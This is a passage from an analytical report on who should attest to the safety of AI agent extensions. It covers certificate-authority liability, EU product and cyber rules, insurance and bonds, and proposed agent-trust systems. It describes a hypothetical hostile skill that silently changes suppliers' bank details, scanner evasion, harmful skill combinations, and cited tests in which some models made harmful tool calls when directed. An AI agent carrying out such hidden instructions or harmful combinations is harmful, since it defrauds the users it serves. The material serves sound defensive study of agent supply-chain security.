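A minimum per person is also difficult to combine with a limit on the total. The CA/Browser Forum's 2017 proposal, *Limitation of Liability and Indemnification*, would have added total limits to the guidelines, including $100,000 for each EV certificate. The current guidelines contain no such figure, but DigiCert's September 2018 agreement for visitors has the same $100,000 limit, plus a $2 million limit across all visitors and certificates. Fifty people claiming $2,000 each would use up the limit for one certificate, and it is hard to see how the next person could receive the minimum.

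Claims from a large breach would exceed any of these sums. The false Google certificate from DigiNotar reached about 300,000 internet addresses. If one person at each address had a valid claim for $2,000, the total would be $600 million. A professional liability policy of $5 million would pay each person less than $17.

### DigiNotar's owner survived

DigiNotar's customers and the people whose email the attackers could read had, at best, a claim against a company with almost nothing left. The American security company VASCO had bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for $12.9 million, according to the Daily Herald's *VASC0 subsidiary in Netherlands declared bankrupt*. On 14 September, after the break-in became public, the Dutch regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court declared it bankrupt the next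 day.

In October, VASCO (2011) expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million on the affair, not counting any claims against itself. Its continuing business earned $24.3 million that year, according to Finextra's *Vasco posts Q4 net income rise*. VASCO had bought DigiNotar's intellectual property separately, before it bought the shares. VASCO's *Form 10-K* says the company expected to keep using this property in its own products after the bankruptcy.

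Shareholders normally lose only what they have invested, so the owner of a failed CA doesn't have to pay the CA's victims. A large company could therefore review agent extensions through a small subsidiary and risk little more than the subsidiary. Even with a legal right to compensation, victims can collect only what the attestor's assets and insurance cover.

### The European rule for qualified certificates

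European law gives victims more help. Article 13 of the eIDAS regulation makes providers of certificates and other trust services liable for damage they cause, intentionally or negligently, by breaking the regulation. The victim must prove intent or negligence unless a national authority has approved the provider as qualified, in which case the provider must prove there was neither.

A presumption of negligence helps victims because the provider usually has the evidence. A website visitor can't know how a CA guarded its keys, and after a break-in the CA may not know either. Under the presumption, missing or unreliable records, like DigiNotar's logs, count against the provider instead of the victim.

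The victim still has to prove that the provider broke the rules and that the breach caused damage. A provider can also exclude liability for some uses, such as transactions above a certain value, if it tells its customers in advance and third parties can recognise the limit. Qualified providers must have enough money or insurance to cover their liability, but this requirement does not settle what happens if the damage is greater than the cover.

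A similar rule would suit companies that charge for reviewing extensions. If invoice-reader turned out to be hostile, the company that reviewed it would have to produce its notes, test results and scanner versions to show that it had done so properly. A company that keeps good records could do this fairly cheaply.

### A magazine's seal of approval

No court appears to have decided who pays when a reviewer wrongly approves an agent extension. A judge would probably turn to cases about other certifiers.

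In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman bought shoes that *Good Housekeeping* had advertised with its seal, then slipped on a vinyl floor and was injured. She said the soles were dangerously slippery and sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher, among others. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Her complaint alleged that it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

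A California appeals court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation, although she had no contract with Hearst. The court reasoned that Hearst used the seal to encourage people to buy, profited from it and could expect readers to rely on it. The court rejected her claims for breach of warranty and strict liability, which would have made Hearst pay for a defective pair even if it had tested the design carefully. The ruling came before any trial, so the court didn't decide whether Hearst had been careless.

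A "reviewed and safe" badge on invoice-reader resembles the seal, especially if the publisher pays for it. But Hanberry was physically injured, while the accountant's firm lost money, and American courts are more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors sued the auditors of a failed computer company. California's Supreme Court held that auditors owe a general duty of care only to their client. Others can sue over a negligent misstatement if the auditor meant to influence them, or a limited group they belong to, in a particular kind of transaction. The firm would argue that the badge is meant for users deciding whether to install the skill. The testing company would reply that it could not have known who those users were or how much money they would risk.

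### The breast-implant audits

The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. PIP had hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system under European law. PIP went bankrupt soon after the fraud came out in 2010, and women with the implants turned to the certifier for compensation.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany for €40,000. The courts there asked the EU's Court of Justice what the certifier had been required to do. It ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or inspect the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide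 when a certifier must compensate them.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. It held that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland didn't protect patients, and saw no breach of duty because nothing had alerted the certifier to the fraud. In 2020, in a health insurer's case over the same implants, the court held that patients could in principle sue a certifier for breaking the medical-device rules, because those rules exist to protect patients. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts. In France, after contradictory rulings, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

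Under both Hanberry and the implant cases, a certifier's liability depends on whether it did the checks it had promised or the rules required, and it does not guarantee the product. For extensions, the Court of Justice's point about warning signs may matter most. A reviewer who missed a well-hidden instruction in invoice-reader would have a reasonable defence, but that defence would be much weaker if a researcher had already reported the skill and the reviewer had left the approval in place.

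### The agent directories' terms

The firm might also claim against the directory that listed invoice-reader. Anthropic's Software Directory Terms, which publishers accept when they submit an extension, require the publisher to indemnify Anthropic. If a user sued Anthropic over the skill, the stranger who wrote it would have to cover the cost. The indemnity is worth little from a stranger without assets, whose extension is more likely to lead to a claim than a large company's.

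Under the same terms, Anthropic has no duty to monitor listed software and may remove any of it at any time, for any reason, without liability to the publisher. Yet Anthropic states in its directory policy that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews" to ensure that software meets its safety and security standards. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can do more than it must. But a user who relied on the policy could compare it with the magazine's assurance in Hanberry. Anthropic could answer that even its Verified label comes with a warning that it isn't a security audit. The policy also bars software that transfers money, which reduces the possible losses, but invoice-reader did its damage without transferring money itself, by changing an account number.

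OpenAI's general terms of use from December 2024 disclaim responsibility for third-party services and cap OpenAI's total liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Under these terms, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $40,000, even with a valid claim against OpenAI. European users have separate terms.

The MCP Registry promises less than Anthropic and is more open about it. Its policy warns that the registry may contain servers the maintainers should already have removed. Unlike Anthropic, it lists its grounds for removal, so a publisher can argue that none of them applies. Because the registry makes no safety promise, the firm would struggle to show that it relied on one.

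### The EU's new product liability rules

Contracts can't exclude every kind of liability. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's computer or remotely. Makers also remain responsible for defects they introduce in later updates.

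However, the directive doesn't help the accountant's firm. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Payments to a thief are a purely financial loss, which the directive leaves to other laws. If invoice-reader had deleted the accountant's family photographs from a home computer, the accountant might be able to claim the cost of restoring them.

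Even then, the directive may not cover the stranger's skill. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects. The directive's preamble also excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. The program that extracts text from PDFs is clearly software. It is unclear whether the prose instructions in SKILL.md are software or information, but a court might well treat them as software because the agent carries them out.

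Under the directive, a marketplace can be liable if it presents a product as its own, or as coming from a seller under its control, and doesn't identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. An agent's maker can also be liable for a component that somebody else adds with its consent. According to the directive's preamble, making the connection possible or recommending a brand doesn't count as consent. An agent maker that reviews an extension, lists it and installs it with one click goes further, but no court has decided whether that counts as consent. Independent reviewers aren't on the directive's list of liable parties, so a claim against one would still depend on national negligence law.

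Countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National laws may also differ on whether a maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product came out.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies without national legislation. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities during a stated support period and assess whether their products comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide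 turnover, whichever is higher.

Fines don't compensate the firm. But a breach of the Act could make an individual's claim easier to prove, because under the Product Liability Directive a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question.

Stores and volunteers have lighter obligations under the Act. A store that distributes software commercially must check that the maker has done the required paperwork, and must stop supplying products it knows don't comply. Hosting open-source code in a public repository doesn't by itself make the host a distributor. Developers who don't supply their software commercially are outside the Act. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face its fines, and the foundation that hosts MCP could be one of these. The Act also lets the European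 Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which might eventually cover some extensions.

### Whether liability would drive attestors away

Supporters of stricter liability can point out that the testing company, unlike the firm, can inspect both invoice-reader and the company's testing methods. If the company had to pay for some of the damage, it would have a reason to spend money on better reviews and turn down work it couldn't do well.

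Opponents can point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives certificates away. It would have found it hard to accept a $2,000 minimum for every visitor, and the web might have stayed less secure as a result. Volunteers who review skills are even less able to take on that liability. With the same minimum, one who approved a single hostile skill with 1,000 users could owe $2 million. Even volunteers who had done nothing wrong might have to pay a lawyer to prove it, and most would sensibly stop reviewing.

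Attestors could also stay in business and promise less. The label on invoice-reader might read "scanned on 3 December with SkillSpector, no high-risk findings" instead of "safe". This is less reassuring but more accurate, and anyone can check it. Attestors might still keep the reassuring tick and put the narrow promise in terms and conditions that nobody reads, as CAs did with their warranties. A platform could prevent this by requiring the label itself to name the check.

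The objections are stronger against a rule that makes attestors pay whenever an approved extension causes harm than against one that makes them pay only when they didn't do the check they described. The second rule is closer to what the courts held in the shoe and implant cases. Under it, a volunteer who truthfully reported having read a file would not be liable, but a company that charged for a full review and ran only a quick scan would be. The presumption of negligence could apply only to paid attestors, since they can afford to keep the necessary records.

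### Insurance and posted bonds

Insurance would make it more likely that victims get paid. Suppose 10,000 accounting firms each have a one in 2,000 chance per year of losing $40,000 to an approved extension. The expected loss is $20 per firm per year, so a policy might cost $30 a year to cover the insurer's expenses as well. These figures are invented, and an insurer would have trouble estimating the real ones because there are few records of such losses.

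A larger problem is that many firms could lose money at once. If one hostile skill redirected $40,000 from each of 1,000 firms, the insurer would owe $40 million, eight times the professional liability cover that CAs must have for extended validation. Insurers would therefore cap the total they would pay for any one extension. Insurance can also make an attestor less careful, because the insurer pays for the attestor's mistakes. Insurers usually counter this by making the policyholder pay the first part of each claim and by charging more after a bad year. They might also inspect an attestor's work before issuing a policy.

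A bond is money the attestor deposits with an independent party, which pays victims if the attestor breaks a stated promise. The money remains available even if the attestor goes bankrupt. The attestor in the earlier example saved $450,000 a year by only scanning, and had a 5% chance of exposure. Scanning alone would no longer be profitable once the attestor stood to lose $9 million ($450,000 ÷ 0.05). With assets of $1 million, it would need an $8 million bond. If tying up that money cost 5% a year, the bond would add $400,000 to its annual costs, or $40 for each of the 10,000 versions it approves. That would nearly double the $50 price of a careful review.

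Bonds of this size would exclude volunteers and most small companies. A platform could instead require bonds only from attestors of extensions that can change payment details or access confidential files, and set the amount by the number of users.

A bond also needs a condition that people can verify without a long lawsuit. One that would work is that the attestor signed a version without running the tests it listed, provided the attestor has to keep the test records and a public log shows what it signed. If the condition were that the attestor approved an unsafe skill, the parties would have the same arguments about negligence that came up in court over the implants, and the money would be locked up until those arguments ended.

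## Platforms, publishers, scanners, independent certifiers and public bodies compared

The testing company is only one of the parties that could vouch for invoice-reader. The agent's maker, the stranger who wrote the skill, a scanning company or a public authority could also do it, or the accountant's firm could decide for itself whether to trust the skill.

### Platforms

The platform that makes the agent can see how an extension behaves across many users, if they let it collect the data. If invoice-reader changes one supplier's bank details at the accountant's firm, nobody there may find it odd. A platform that saw the skill do this at 300 firms in a week would have good reason to investigate. It could then disable the skill everywhere, because its software decides what runs. The largest platforms also have more money to spend on reviews and damages than any other private candidate, even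 if their terms of use now exclude liability for those damages.

A platform reviews the extensions in its own catalogue, and some of them may compete with its own products. A platform that sold a bookkeeping feature, for example, would gain by leaving a rival extension such as invoice-reader in the review queue for months. Google has a similar conflict of interest because it supervises CAs while running one itself, but its CA has to report its mistakes in public. Agent platforms publish nothing comparable about their reviews, so they can't yet cite Google's example in their defence.

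### Publishers

The stranger who wrote invoice-reader knows the code better than any reviewer will, and can sign a new version in seconds for almost nothing. Signing requires no company's permission, so a hobbyist gets the same treatment as Microsoft. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* proposes, as future work, a version of Sigstore for skills in which outsiders could also rebuild a package to check that it matches its source.

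Signing and logging prove only where a skill came from. An attacker who publishes under a registered name can sign and log a malicious skill as easily as anyone else. Supporters of signing answer that a known origin has to come first, because bans, reputations and lawsuits all need a name to attach to. That argument is persuasive for a company with a reputation to protect, but an unknown publisher can abandon a bad name and get a new one for the price of a domain, so a clean record on a new name means little.

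### Scanning companies

Only software can check every version of every skill and repeat the check daily. Even an imperfect scan can remove most hostile skills from a marketplace.

Scanners tend to miss the same things, as AIR showed when its test skill passed every scanner it tried. Scanning companies can reply that they improve quickly once somebody documents an error, and that a marketplace can combine tools that work differently. Combining tools helps if one reads the files and another runs the skill, but much less if both send the same files to similar language models.

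### Independent certifiers

A company that reviewed only bookkeeping skills could keep a test ledger, a set of tricky invoices and staff who understand supplier fraud. A general reviewer with thousands of extensions to check is unlikely to have any of these. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that certificates could start a race to the top, because developers have a reason to adopt good practices if other parties can choose to deal only with agents certified for them.

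Chan and colleagues also note that certifiers may be incompetent or too close to the companies they certify. Besides Edelman's results on TRUSTe, they cite research that found it often didn't check the privacy policies it claimed to verify. They propose supervising certifiers and making them disclose their methods. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that it would also help to stop companies from choosing their own certifiers. Even then, specialist certifiers would be slow, and few would bother to certify a skill that has 40 users.

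### Public and accredited bodies

Unlike a company, a public authority can demand records, fine an attestor that lied, and keep operating when the market for reviews collapses. It also has no catalogue of extensions to fill. Chan and colleagues expect high demand for certification in government and in regulated fields such as health, where software already has to meet quality standards.

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) set out the case against relying on governments. Drafting and consultation take so long that rules tend to fit the AI that existed when they were drafted, and the European Union, the United States and China are writing conflicting rules. In an invented example of the delay, if certification took 90 days and the extension invoice-reader changed every week, the certified version would be about 13 releases old when it was approved.

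Governments could avoid most of this by accrediting testing companies instead of reviewing skills themselves. An authority would examine each company once a year, much as European authorities supervise qualified CAs, and the company would examine each release. The dispute over Article 45 shows that a government could still protect a company that platforms have good reason to drop.

### An organisation's own approved list

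The accountant's firm knows things no outsider does, such as which folder holds the tax returns and who may change a supplier's record. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) argues for local decisions, using Google's MCP server for Gmail as an example. A website certificate shows that an agent has reached Google, but not whether a particular hospital or bank wants its agent to use that server, for which data, or with which tools. In Metere's system, the organisation lists each server and the tools its agent may use there. The list for Gmail can allow only searching and drafting, in which case the software refuses a request to delete the mailbox before anything reaches the network.

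Metere, whose company sells the software, had a language model invent 27,025 different tool names to try to get past a list of approved tools, and the software refused all of them. This is unsurprising because the software accepts only exact matches, but it does show that the check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Local lists are weak because most firms can't tell a good extension from a bad one. An accountant who approves invoice-reader after reading its description adds no assurance that it is good. A small firm could instead accept a professional association's list and keep only the decisions about its own folders and staff.

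### The candidates scored

The scores are rough judgements about a typical member of each group. "Speed of withdrawal" means how soon a bad approval stops affecting users' computers.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the extension | Independence | Reach | Speed of withdrawal | Ability to pay damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Medium: sees use, but often not a server's code | Low | High: all its users | High | High |
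| Publisher | High | None | High: any platform that accepts the signature | Low: can't disable copies | Usually low |
| Scanning company | Low to medium | Medium | High | Medium: quick to warn, but others must act | Medium |
| Independent certifier | High within its speciality | Medium, depending on who pays | Low | Medium | Low without insurance or a bond |
| Public or accredited body | Low to medium | High towards the market, lower towards its government | Medium: one country or bloc | Low | Medium: often needs a court case |
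| Organisation's own list | High on its data, low on the code | High | Low: itself | High on its own computers | None: it bears the loss |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because how much each column matters depends on the skill. Reach and speed may be enough for a skill that changes the tone of emails, but the firm would care far more about knowledge and money for one that edits bank details. The main argument for dividing the work is that no candidate scores well on both independence and reach.

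### The Agent Name Service

Several groups have proposed systems for agents that borrow directly from CAs. The best known is the Agent Name Service (ANS). Its original design, described in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), gave agents structured names and certificates under a registry's own CA. A registration authority would check applicants, sometimes with human review. The registry or another agent could then test whether an agent could do what it claimed. For example, it could send a sentiment-analysis agent a text whose sentiment was already known.

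The second version does less. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, limit the registration authority to one question, "Who are you?" Suppose the maker of the ledger software wants to register its remote service:

1. The company proves to a registration authority that it controls its domain, through the same kind of automated check that Let's Encrypt uses.
2. A public CA issues an ordinary certificate for the domain. A private CA issues a second one for a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.0.0.ledger.example.com.
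3. The registration authority records the event in a public log.
4. An agent that wants to connect can check the ordinary certificate (Bronze), compare it with a fingerprint in the domain's settings (Silver), and also look up the registration in the log (Gold).

Any change to the software requires a new version number and a new certificate. This addresses services that change after approval, but only if the company is honest. The log proves only which version the company declared, and Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is actually running to future work. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a registry that revokes the old version's certificate immediately, whereas the draft lets both versions stay active with no retirement date.

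Third-party attestors would supply audits and security reports in a separate layer, and a third layer would provide ratings of past behaviour. Courtney and colleagues don't yet explain how attestors would be admitted. They list accreditation as future work, along with a body like the CA/Browser Forum and rules on fees, disputes and root keys. Any organisation may run a registration authority, and they acknowledge that one company could run both the authority and the log that records its actions, and could then forge entries. They propose publishing the log's root hash on an independent ledger to address this.

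GoDaddy, which sells domain names and employs the draft's first author, is more confident. In a presentation to the domain industry, GoDaddy (2026) summarised the system as "ANS = DNS + SSL" and described it as subject to existing governance, including the CA/Browser Forum. This holds for the ordinary certificate, but the forum's rules forbid public CAs from issuing the second kind, so the design needs a private CA with its own policy. Existing rules therefore don't cover the new part of ANS. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intends to launch ANS as an open standard, which could provide a place to address these questions.

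### Federated agent CAs

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe a system with no common authority. Each organisation runs a CA for its own agents and exchanges public keys with the partners it chooses. A CA can vouch only for agents of its own organisation, so a break-in at the ledger company wouldn't let anyone impersonate the accountant's bank. If a partner can no longer be trusted, each organisation revokes it separately.

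The system also compares the caller's model, tools and standing instructions with an approved record, and applies rules to each tool call. Nguyen and Husain tested it in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five language models. The system raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%.

- For a certificate that a CA issued for somebody else's organisation, the share rose from 75% to 100%.
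- For a request from a revoked partner, it rose from 37% to 93% once the system checked for revocation.
- For a secretly replaced model, it rose from 0% to 100%.
- For hostile instructions hidden in data, it hardly moved, from 51% to 52%.

Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise when no check targeted the attack. They ran everything in one process on one machine, and inferred some results from how the checks work instead of measuring them. The comparison of models and tools also relies on a report from the caller's own computer, which a compromised computer could falsify.

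This arrangement suits a few organisations that already know each other. Eight members need 28 key exchanges to connect every pair, and 1,000 members would need 499,500. It also doesn't help the accountant with a stranger's skill, since the stranger belongs to no federation.

### Certificates for a fixed set of tools

Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent's credentials usually stay valid when it gains new tools. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's complete tool list in its certificate, covering each tool's version, code hash and permissions. The software recomputes the hash whenever the agent requests access and refuses the request if the hash has changed. If the accountant adds a mail skill, the agent loses access to the ledger until a person or organisation with authority over the agent approves the new set of tools.

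Authority starts with people and organisations. An agent can pass on some of its permissions to another agent, but it can't vouch for a person. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets permissions only shrink as they pass from developer to operator to running agent. It has skill distributors and tool providers issue the credentials for their own products and makes a registry's endorsement optional, so the publisher is again the main attestor.

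Zhou's rule would catch a silently added tool, but for closed software the hash covers only the public description, so a remote server's code can change without affecting the certificate. Somebody also has to approve every update. With 20 extensions that each change once a week, the accountant would face almost three approvals a day and would probably stop reading them.

### Lists of signing authorities

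*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a design closer to a browser's root store. The agent software carries a list of signers, each with a public key and the highest sensitivity level it may vouch for. Before loading a skill, the software finds the signer on the list, verifies the signature, and checks that the skill's level exceeds neither the signer's limit nor the user's clearance. A skill without evidence of testing counts as unverified. Metere's system treats MCP servers in much the same way.

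Whoever runs the agent software decides which signers to admit, so a firm could accept the testing company for ordinary bookkeeping and nobody for payroll. Both designs lock the list of signers when the software starts, to prevent an attacker from adding one. The lock also prevents the firm from removing a compromised signer until it restarts the software with a new list. Metere's signers can have expiry dates, but he leaves revoking individual server approvals to future work.

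*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a more centralised system. A root platform authorises registrars, verifies the skills and MCP services they submit, and publishes them with a signed proof. One authority can set common rules and remove a bad registrar quickly, but everyone then depends on it. Xu works at CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, and other governments would surely want their own root platforms. Xu lists coordination between several root platforms as unfinished.

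### When approved extensions combine harmfully

Suppose invoice-reader can only read files and a separate mail skill can only send them. An attestor could reasonably approve both, but an agent that has both can send a client's tax return to a stranger.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how often skills that are safe alone become risky together. They used software to identify which of eight abilities each of 1,520 ClawHub skills had, and defined ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data. Of these skills, 869 already had a risky combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and the software flagged 22.25% of these pairs as risky. A person examined a sample of 200 flags with the help of two language models. Weighted by how common each combination was, about 18% of the flags pointed to a real risk (uncertainty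 range 11% to 27%). If the same proportion holds for pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky.

At that rate, the software would flag about 42 of the 190 pairs in an agent with 20 randomly picked skills, each safe alone, and about eight would be real risks. These are opportunities for harm, not attacks, and real users don't pick skills at random.

Whether an agent acts on such an opportunity depends heavily on its model. Wang and colleagues gave agents pairs of skills that could together download and run a program, then directly asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a harmful tool call in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often when no skills were installed, presumably because the agents could already download and run programs without them.

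*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested cases in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. One skill might list supplier records that look like duplicates, and the other delete whatever records it receives. With only the first skill, the attacks never succeeded, and with only the second, they succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With both, they succeeded in more than 90% of trials on DeepSeek-V4 and less often on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The combination matters more here, probably because the harmful target came from the first skill's output rather than from an explicit request.

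An attestor that reviews one skill at a time can't prevent this. A marketplace of 100,000 skills has about five billion pairs, so nobody will review them in advance either. The platform or the firm can check the set that is actually installed, and Wang and colleagues' software does this in under a millisecond. The CA-style proposals help less:

| Proposal | Who admits attestors | How a bad one is removed | Harmful combinations |
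|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Undecided | Undecided, though authorities can revoke individual registrations | Outside its scope |
| Federated agent CAs | Each organisation picks its partners | Each organisation revokes it separately | Rules on single tool calls, plus a flag for review when one request reads private data from two offices |
| Certificates for a fixed tool set | The person or organisation at the top of the chain | Revocation from above | Somebody approves the whole set, but gets no test for judging it |
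| Lists of signing authorities | Whoever runs the agent software | A new list at the next restart, or expiry | Limits apply to each skill or server separately |

### Limiting what an extension can reach

Many security engineers would say that who should vouch for an extension is the wrong question. Reviewers miss things, keys get stolen and approved servers change, so it is safer to assume that any extension may be hostile and restrict what it can access. The restriction works no matter who vouched for the extension. The best support for this view comes from Aun and colleagues, whose isolation method stopped every detected leak from tools with valid signatures but hostile code.

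Containment could also have saved the firm's $40,000. If the ledger had required a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by phone, invoice-reader couldn't have redirected the payment on its own. Many firms already apply this rule to their employees, and it doesn't require an attestor.

A useful extension needs some dangerous permissions. Invoice-reader has to write to the ledger, and a permission that lets it enter the right amount also lets it enter the wrong one. Metere concedes that his system doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that an agent can take a series of individually authorised steps and reach a result that nobody approved. People can confirm the few steps that matter most, but if the accountant has to confirm every entry, the extension saves no time.

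Containment therefore narrows the attestor's job without ending it. Four tasks remain:

- **Accuracy.** Somebody has to test whether the skill reads amounts and dates correctly.
- **Permissions.** Somebody has to judge whether a skill that asks to read the whole disk really needs more than one folder.
- **The barrier itself.** Four major agents failed to check which version of a plugin they had installed, so users shouldn't take a platform's word that its sandbox works.
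- **Remote services.** The firm can limit what it sends to the ledger company's server, but not what happens there.

A platform should limit what extensions can do before it relies on certification, because those limits also reduce the harm from an attestor's mistakes. For a skill that only reads public web pages, certification may add little once good limits are in place.

### What remains open about certifying agents

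Chan and colleagues consider certificates for whole agents. Such a certificate could state what tools an agent has, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive data. They leave several questions open, and extensions make most of them harder to answer.

One question is who should make each claim, and how others could verify it. Chan and colleagues advise that a certificate should contain only what people can feasibly know about the agent. A promise that an agent will never break a safety rule may not meet that standard, and could give false confidence. A list of the agent's tools does meet it, but goes out of date when someone installs another tool.

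A certificate also has to match the agent at hand. Two accountants may use the same model in the same software, but if only one uses invoice-reader, a certificate for one agent is weak evidence about the other. Zhou's hash of the tool list partly addresses this problem, as does Nguyen and Husain's signed report if the computer that produces it can be trusted.

Chan and colleagues also ask when a certificate should lapse, since claims about an agent's behaviour may become outdated as it runs. For extensions, a new version is an obvious trigger, but an agent that remembers past sessions can change without one. The remaining questions are how to supervise certifiers and what people can do about a wrong certificate. Certifiers might also have a role after harm has occurred. Chan and colleagues suggest that if a bank agreed to reverse payments that an attacker had tricked an agent into making,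 an auditor could certify that the trick had taken place.

### One division of labour for invoice-reader

The following hypothetical example divides the work so that each party attests to what it can know. Version 1.5 of invoice-reader contains hidden code that waits 40 days and then changes suppliers' account numbers.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Publisher | Signs version 1.5 and records its hash in a public log |
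| Day 0 | Two scanning companies | One reads the files and the other runs the skill. Both log a pass, with the scanner's version |
| Day 3 | Testing company | Enters 200 test invoices, finds no changed bank details, and signs that statement |
| Day 3 | Platform | Confirms that the company may vouch for bookkeeping skills, and lists the version |
| Day 4 | Accountant's firm | Approves this exact version for the invoice folder and the ledger, and requires a person to confirm new bank details |
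| Day 40, 10:00 | Accountant | Sees an unexpected request to change an account number, phones the supplier, refuses and reports the skill |
| Day 40, 11:00 | Platform | Pauses new installations while an employee investigates |
| Day 40, 15:00 | Platform | Confirms the attack and blocks the version and the publisher's key. Agents that check hourly stop the skill by 16:00 |
| Day 41 | Testing company | Uses the log to find its other approvals based on the same test, and repeats them with the computer's clock set forward |

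Under rules like those in Gujarat, the platform assigns the testing company, pays it with money from publishers, and checks its work. A public body accredits the testing companies and inspects their records once a year. Its slowness does little harm because it doesn't examine invoice-reader itself.

The attack got past the publisher's signature, both scanners and a competent review. The firm's own rule stopped it, and the accountant's report protected everyone else. The platform remains the weakest point because it chooses the reviewers, lists the skill and controls the recall. If it ignored the report, outsiders could use the public log to show which version it was still offering, but only the platform could disable the copies.

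Suppose another firm had no rule about bank details and lost $40,000 that morning. The firm asks the testing company for the test records. If the company never ran the 200 invoices, its bond pays the firm. If the company ran them all and reported the result truthfully, it did what it had promised, and the firm must claim on its own insurance or bear the loss.
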